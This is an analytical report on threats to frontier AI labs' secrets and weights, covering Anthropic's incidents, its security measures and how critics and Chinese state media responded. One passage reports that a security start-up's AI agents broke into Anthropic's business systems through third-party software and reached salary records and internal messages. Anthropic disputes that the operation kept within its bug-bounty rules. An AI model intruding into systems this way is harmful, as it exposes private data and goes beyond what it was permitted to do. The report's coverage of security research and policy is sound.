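In April, contractors at companies that label training data for Anthropic used a flaw in a data-collection platform to obtain an access key. The key gave them about two weeks of access to several models, including Mythos Preview. Anthropic contained the problem within 90 minutes of learning about it and said nobody had accessed model weights. The contractors could query the models, which is closer to the access needed for distillation than to a theft of methods.

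In October, researchers at the security start-up Cathedral said their AI agents had taken under 12 hours to enter Anthropic's business systems through third-party software, and had reached salary records and internal messages. According to eSecurity Planet's *AI Agents Breached Anthropic's Business Systems* (2026), Anthropic confirmed a limited intrusion that exposed some customers' contact and account details, but said no weights, source code or conversations were exposed. Anthropic accused Cathedral of overstating the risk and breaking the rules of its bug-bounty programme, which pays outsiders to report security flaws. Cathedral replied that it had followed research standards.

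The dispute over what Cathedral reached matters for algorithmic secrets because employees discuss their work in internal messages. OpenAI's employees did so on the forum that an intruder read in 2023. If Cathedral's agents could read messages between Anthropic's researchers, they might have found something valuable without accessing the weights. Salary records could also help a foreign recruiter decide whom to approach. But neither side has said that the agents found a training method, and the messages may have been about ordinary business.

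### Anthropic's responses

In September 2025 Anthropic stopped selling to companies anywhere in the world that are more than half owned, directly or indirectly, by companies based in China or other countries it does not serve. It said such customers could be forced to share data with intelligence services and could use Claude to improve their own models through distillation. This closed a legal route to Claude's answers but did not stop the fraudulent accounts, and sales restrictions do not prevent an employee from leaking a method.

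Anthropic made larger internal changes in April 2026, after deciding that its exposure to attack was growing faster than its defences. According to Anthropic's *Improving our alignment and security efforts* (2026), it moved about 150 product engineers to security, reliability and privacy, and paused most new product features. It also reduced the number of people and automated accounts with standing access to systems holding model weights or customer data, and set its computing clusters to block all outgoing traffic by default. Anthropic named theft of intellectual property as a risk alongside theft of weights, but most of the measures it described would do more to protect weights.

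By early summer most of the teams had met their targets, and Anthropic has given itself until 1 July 2027 to complete most of a longer list of improvements. In its August risk report, the company said the task will get harder because it is adding computing capacity at several providers, some with weaker security than others, and because it expects attackers' abilities to improve faster than its defences. It also said its measures against distillation may make theft more attractive, since a rival that can no longer copy Claude by training on its answers has more reason to steal the weights. Such a rival would also have more reason to steal Anthropic's methods.

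Anthropic has also begun to give outside evaluators the kind of access its employees have. This makes the company's safety claims easier to check, but it means more people might learn secrets worth stealing.

In *We Must Pace the Frontier, Part 2*, Amodei (2026) announced on 30 November 2026 that Anthropic had delayed the main training of its next model by at least six weeks, until January, to improve security and alignment. He said that no incident had prompted the delay. It gives Anthropic time to strengthen its defences before there are new weights to steal. But smaller-scale research continues, and a company can discover and test new training methods through such research, so the number of secrets worth stealing may keep growing during the delay.

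The delay also shortens Anthropic's lead by about as much as a Chinese rival would gain by stealing a single 1.2x method. If better security prevents even one such theft, Anthropic may lose no ground overall to that rival, although American competitors would still have gained six weeks.

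## How observers and critics responded

A March 2025 report by TechCrunch, an American technology news site, shaped much of the coverage. Slashdot's discussion page *Anthropic CEO Says Spies Are After $100 Million AI Secrets* reprints the report's opening. TechCrunch wrote that Amodei was worried that spies, "likely from China", were obtaining AI companies' algorithmic secrets. That is slightly stronger than what he said, but the report also quoted him directly, including the words "they may be succeeding".

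Some coverage left out this doubt. Techzine's *Anthropic CEO warns of Chinese spying on AI companies* said Amodei assumes that "there have already been successes in obtaining sensitive information", but he had said only that there might be. Techzine made a similar mistake when it reported that AI already generated 90 percent of code. According to the Council on Foreign Relations transcript, Amodei expected that to happen in three to six months.

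Ukrainska Pravda's *Anthropic asks the US government to protect American AI companies* was more careful, saying that spies "could be gaining access". Outlook Business' *Anthropic CEO Dario Amodei Warns of Chinese Espionage Threats* was also tentative, but described Amodei as asking for stricter rules to protect "patented innovations". Patenting a method requires publishing it, so a patented method can't be an algorithmic secret.

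### Replies to the remark itself

Slashdot readers, many of them programmers, responded to the espionage remark within days, and most were hostile. Some disputed the facts. One who claimed long experience with proprietary code said they had never seen a few lines worth anything like $100 million and that software doesn't work that way. Others disagreed. One had seen original ideas that took only a handful of lines, and another pointed out that a neural network's design can be very short even though training it takes enormous computation. Those who disagreed had the better argument, because a method's length has little to do with how much computing it saves.

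Another reader thought that other bright people would eventually work out any method that short. That is probably true of most such methods, but a thief would still get them sooner.

Several readers attacked Amodei's motive, accusing him of trying to impress investors or get a government handout. Others criticized his call for government help, and one wrote that someone who keeps a Picasso at home should do more than lock the door. Anthropic can pay for its own locks and guards, but it can't run an intelligence service, so it would need a government to warn it that a particular spy agency was recruiting its staff.

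These comments were anonymous, so they are weak evidence about AI. But they raised several objections that better-known critics later made to Amodei's policy on China.

### Theft as one cause among several

In testimony to the U.S. Senate Committee on the Judiciary in April 2026, Helen Toner accepted that the threat was real but warned against explaining China's progress by theft alone (Toner 2026). Toner leads Georgetown University's Center for Security and Emerging Technology and sat on OpenAI's board from 2021 to 2023. She was speaking at a hearing on Chinese theft of American innovation, not responding to Amodei's remark.

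Toner described algorithmic secrets much as Amodei had, and added that researchers often carry them in their heads from one employer or country to another.

Toner said that thieves had already taken several kinds of trade secrets. She described the 2023 intrusion at OpenAI as a theft of algorithmic secrets and said that Linwei Ding had stolen mainly hardware secrets from Google. Two weeks before she testified, hackers had also taken four terabytes of data from Mercor, which supplies training data to leading American AI companies. Her examples support the claim that these companies are vulnerable, but they are weaker evidence of state espionage, especially since a judge later threw out Ding's convictions on that charge.

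She also called Chinese AI scientists and engineers "genuinely innovative" and said policy should not assume that China's advances rest solely on theft. She thought distillation gave Chinese companies some benefit but was unlikely to be the main reason they keep up. If she is right, perfect security would not stop them from following closely behind.

Theft could matter a great deal when the American lead is only several months, even if Chinese engineers made nearly all of their progress themselves. Toner did not claim to know how much theft contributes, and urged the FBI and intelligence agencies to find out more.

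Toner wanted a broader remedy than a crackdown on distillation, though she disputed neither Amodei's facts nor his motive. She asked the Justice Department to clarify that AI companies may cooperate on security without breaking competition law, because company lawyers were limiting what the companies shared. She also asked Congress to consider removing legal barriers to intensive vetting and monitoring of staff, which state employment law may discourage. This would address the insider threat, which Anthropic's requests to the White House had largely left out.

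### Whether insecure companies should race

*The frontier labs are about to hand superintelligence to China* (Harjas, 2026), a December post on the discussion site LessWrong, uses the warning as an argument against the companies. Harjas is more certain than Amodei was in 2025 that foreign hackers could steal the companies' secrets, but disagrees with him about the remedy.

AI companies say they must advance quickly to keep the United States ahead of China. But if China can steal what they build, Harjas argues, advancing quickly also helps China. The danger is greatest with an AI system that can do AI research better than people. If China stole one, the United States would lose its lead just when it needed time for safety work. Harjas concludes that the country should not let its companies build more advanced AI until they can stop states from stealing it.

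The post opens with the example of Hacktron, a security start-up that broke into OpenAI in July by taking over two employees' accounts. According to the news story Harjas links, the hackers reached OpenAI's internal code, where an intruder may well find algorithmic secrets. But Harjas's argument is mainly about stealing a finished model, and access to the code doesn't give an intruder the model's weights. The low security ratings that Anthropic and OpenAI received on RAND's scale are better evidence that a state could also take the weights.

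Amodei would answer that China might not wait. He told ChinaTalk in February 2025 that people who say China would jump ahead if the United States slowed itself down are "absolutely correct". An American company with more chips than the thief could also run more copies of the same automated researcher, so it might keep some of its advantage after the theft.

Whether a delay is worthwhile depends on how much security it buys. Suppose the United States is eight months ahead, and that a theft would wipe out the whole lead. If the chance of theft is 50 percent, the expected lead is four months. Now suppose American companies stop for two months to improve security while China keeps going:

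| Chance of theft after the delay | Remaining lead if nothing is stolen | Expected lead |
|---|---|---|
| 20% | 6 months | 4.8 months |
| 33% | 6 months | 4 months |
| 40% | 6 months | 3.6 months |

The delay is worthwhile only if it brings the chance of theft below about a third. These numbers are invented, but they illustrate where Harjas and Amodei could disagree while accepting the same facts. A company that could greatly improve its security in two months should probably pause to do so. If keeping out a determined state would take years, pausing for that long could use up the entire lead. Harjas could answer that a lead is worth little if China can steal it at any time.

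### Self-interest and cold-war thinking

The critics who accuse Amodei of self-interest or cold-war thinking were mostly responding to his essays and Anthropic's policy papers of 2026, which called for chip controls and a crackdown on distillation. Their criticism therefore applies only indirectly to his claim about algorithmic secrets.

In *Dario Amodei Anoints Himself U.S. Secretary of State and Ambassador to China* (2026), Alex Shultz, who writes the newsletter Hard Reset, welcomed the proposal in Amodei's September essay to put outside evaluators inside AI companies. But he objected to a company founder making diplomatic recommendations that inflame relations with China. He called distillation a commercial concern rather than a national security threat. He also said Amodei had implied, without evidence, that people in China don't worry about losing control of AI.

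Amodei had offered some evidence for that view on ChinaTalk, where he said he understood that American officials who tried to discuss AI safety with China had found little interest. But that evidence was second-hand and is now old. Castillo and Chan (2026) reported in the Associated Press story *Beijing hits back at Anthropic CEO’s call to curb China's AI development* that the head of China's Ministry of State Security had called for faster work on a system to manage AI security risks.

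Shultz's distinction between commerce and security is also hard to maintain, because a copied model can both take customers from Anthropic and help a foreign military.

In *The Race to What?* (2026), Stefan Bauschard, who writes a newsletter on AI and education, called Amodei's claim that a Chinese lead would gravely endanger the world "more asserted than demonstrated". He agreed that the United States can't simply stop while China continues. But he argued that China might lead in robots or factories while the United States led in the strongest models, and that a small advantage in models does not by itself produce drones, minerals or trained soldiers. He also worried that if Beijing expected an overwhelming American lead, it might attack Taiwan or disrupt American AI development before that lead became permanent.

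Bauschard disputes Amodei's remedy and some of his facts, but says little about his motive. Bauschard's worry about provoking China is a stronger objection to chip controls than to better security, because an American company that protects its own methods doesn't deny China anything it could legitimately buy.

Amodei told ChinaTalk that he wanted the United States to negotiate from strength, not to "crush our adversaries". He suggested renting AI to people in China for work such as developing cancer drugs while blocking military uses. Anthropic does not offer this, and Chhabra told the Senate in December 2025 that no other frontier AI company had gone as far as Anthropic in refusing Chinese customers. Chinese readers thus have some reason to doubt the part of the plan that would give people in China access to AI.

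Chinese state media focused on Anthropic's motives. In May 2026, Tang and Hu (2026) wrote in *Anthropic's Bid to Curb China's AI Sector Serves Its Own Business Interests*, a comment in the state newspaper Science and Technology Daily, that Anthropic's policy paper of that month was essentially an attempt to protect its own business. Li Yang developed the charge that July in *Closed-model protection call due to anxiety of competition* (2026), published in China Daily, another state newspaper. Anthropic keeps its models closed, while Chinese companies publish theirs and sell access cheaply. Li argued that Anthropic was calling for security measures because it feared losing customers to these companies.

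Li also wrote that Washington had produced no public evidence that Chinese companies had illegally extracted model weights or data, and that American companies use distillation too. He was right that no public case shows a Chinese company stealing a frontier model's weights. But distillation doesn't require stolen weights, and American companies that distil their own models are not copying a competitor's.

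In September, six weeks after Li's article, *US Agencies Warn China Is Systematically Extracting Frontier AI Capabilities* (Townsend, 2026) reported that the National Security Agency, the FBI and the federal cybersecurity agency CISA had all said China-based companies were distilling American models. China's Commerce Ministry has denied that this happens on an industrial scale, according to *Anthropic CEO Criticized Over Anti-China AI Stance* (ChinaTechNews, 2026).

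The reaction was harsher after Amodei published *We Must Pace the Frontier* on 12 September. An editorial in the Global Times, a Chinese state-backed tabloid, called the essay a "Cold War playbook", according to The Straits Times' *China’s Global Times blasts Anthropic’s calls to slow AI* (2026). When asked about the essay, Guo Jiakun, a spokesman for China's Foreign Ministry, said that "fearmongering, confrontation and vicious competition" would only disrupt efforts to govern AI.

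Sputnik, a Russian state media outlet, reprinted a separate Global Times article as *Anthropic CEO’s China AI Curbs Draw Criticism as ‘Hostile’ and ‘Groundless’* (2026). In it, technology commentator Xiang Ligang said Amodei was contradicting himself by wanting China's cooperation while trying to slow its progress. Xiao Qian of Tsinghua University said Amodei was trying to protect his company's competitive advantage.

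The article also quoted The Atlantic's description of sceptics who see the essay as a marketing pitch. ChinaTechNews' summary attributed that view to the magazine itself, another case of a later account dropping a qualification.

Anthropic has a commercial interest in what Amodei says. Chip controls and action against distillation would hold back its Chinese competitors. Frightening announcements can also attract customers, as *Spotting cybercrime is working for Anthropic’s marketing* (Jones, 2025) argued about the company's report on hackers who had used Claude.

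But the warnings have probably lost Anthropic business too. Ars Technica's *How Anthropic may have talked itself into an AI export ban* (June 2026) reported that the US government had barred foreign nationals from using Anthropic's latest models, and that critics accused the company of helping to cause the ban. Admitting that spies may be stealing its secrets is also unlikely to reassure customers who trust Anthropic with their data.

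Someone's interest in making a claim doesn't show that it is false. Amodei's interest is a good reason not to accept his $100 million figure or his suspicion of theft on his word alone, but it has no bearing on evidence from other people. Chinese state media also have an interest, since they speak for a government that wants access to American chips, but that doesn't make Li wrong about the lack of evidence on weights.

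### Chinese researchers

Some of the strongest anger at Anthropic comes from people who build AI in China. In *How Chinese AI Radicalizes*, an article for ChinaTalk, Irene Zhang (2026) discusses a 13 September blog post in which Liu Shengyu, a researcher at DeepSeek, wrote that Anthropic controlling the most advanced AI would be as serious as Hitler getting the atomic bomb before the Allies. Zhang called the comparison abhorrent, but found that commenters on Chinese technology sites overwhelmingly supported Liu.

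Liu disputes Amodei's motive and remedy but not his claim that spies are after American secrets. He said he stayed at DeepSeek partly because he wants the best AI to be cheap and open to everyone. He also said he felt forced to keep working because other companies would develop the technology anyway, and Amodei makes a similar argument about the United States and China.

Zhang thinks many Chinese observers misread Amodei. She told a Chinese attendee at a machine-learning conference in Seoul that Amodei sincerely believes democracies should lead in such a powerful technology. The man was baffled that this was the whole explanation. According to Zhang, political analysts in Beijing look for commercial motives or a coordinated plot, while Chinese technologists believed until recently that they and their American counterparts had the same aims.

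Amodei had tried to prevent this reaction in February 2025, when ChinaTalk's Jordan Schneider asked what he would say to Chinese students in the West who wondered why they should work for him. He answered that he was concerned about authoritarian government, not Chinese people, and that his view would be completely different if China had become more liberal. He said he had "no beef" with talented researchers wherever they worked. He hoped first that DeepSeek's engineers would come to work in the United States, for Anthropic or another company.

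Amodei's distinction between governments and people answers the charge of prejudice as far as his intentions go, but it doesn't settle what happens to Chinese employees when a company starts looking for spies. A manager told that China recruits insiders may still begin to distrust colleagues with family there. If those colleagues leave, China may gain their skills. Toner asked for "a scalpel" for this reason. She wanted companies to identify people who should not have access to the most sensitive secrets, and to monitor those who do, without broad measures against immigrants.

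At least one researcher has turned against Anthropic for reasons other than China. In *Two missing pieces in the AI safety discussion*, Smith (2026) quotes Jacob Coxon, who resigned from the company in September 2026 and accused Anthropic and OpenAI of racing to self-improving superintelligence and "gambling with our lives".

One Slashdot reader said that what Amodei calls espionage is just people learning from each other's work, and that AI would advance faster if everyone shared. That description fits published research and much of the talk at conferences, but not breaking into a company's messages.

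Amodei doesn't want everything kept secret either. He told ChinaTalk he would be happy for DeepSeek to copy Anthropic's safety methods, and Anthropic has published its research on how models work internally. Toner likewise argued that the public could learn about a model's risks, test results and intended behaviour without learning how to build it. The difficult cases are methods that make a model both safer and more capable. Publishing one helps Anthropic's rivals compete, but keeping it secret may leave their models more dangerous than they need to be.
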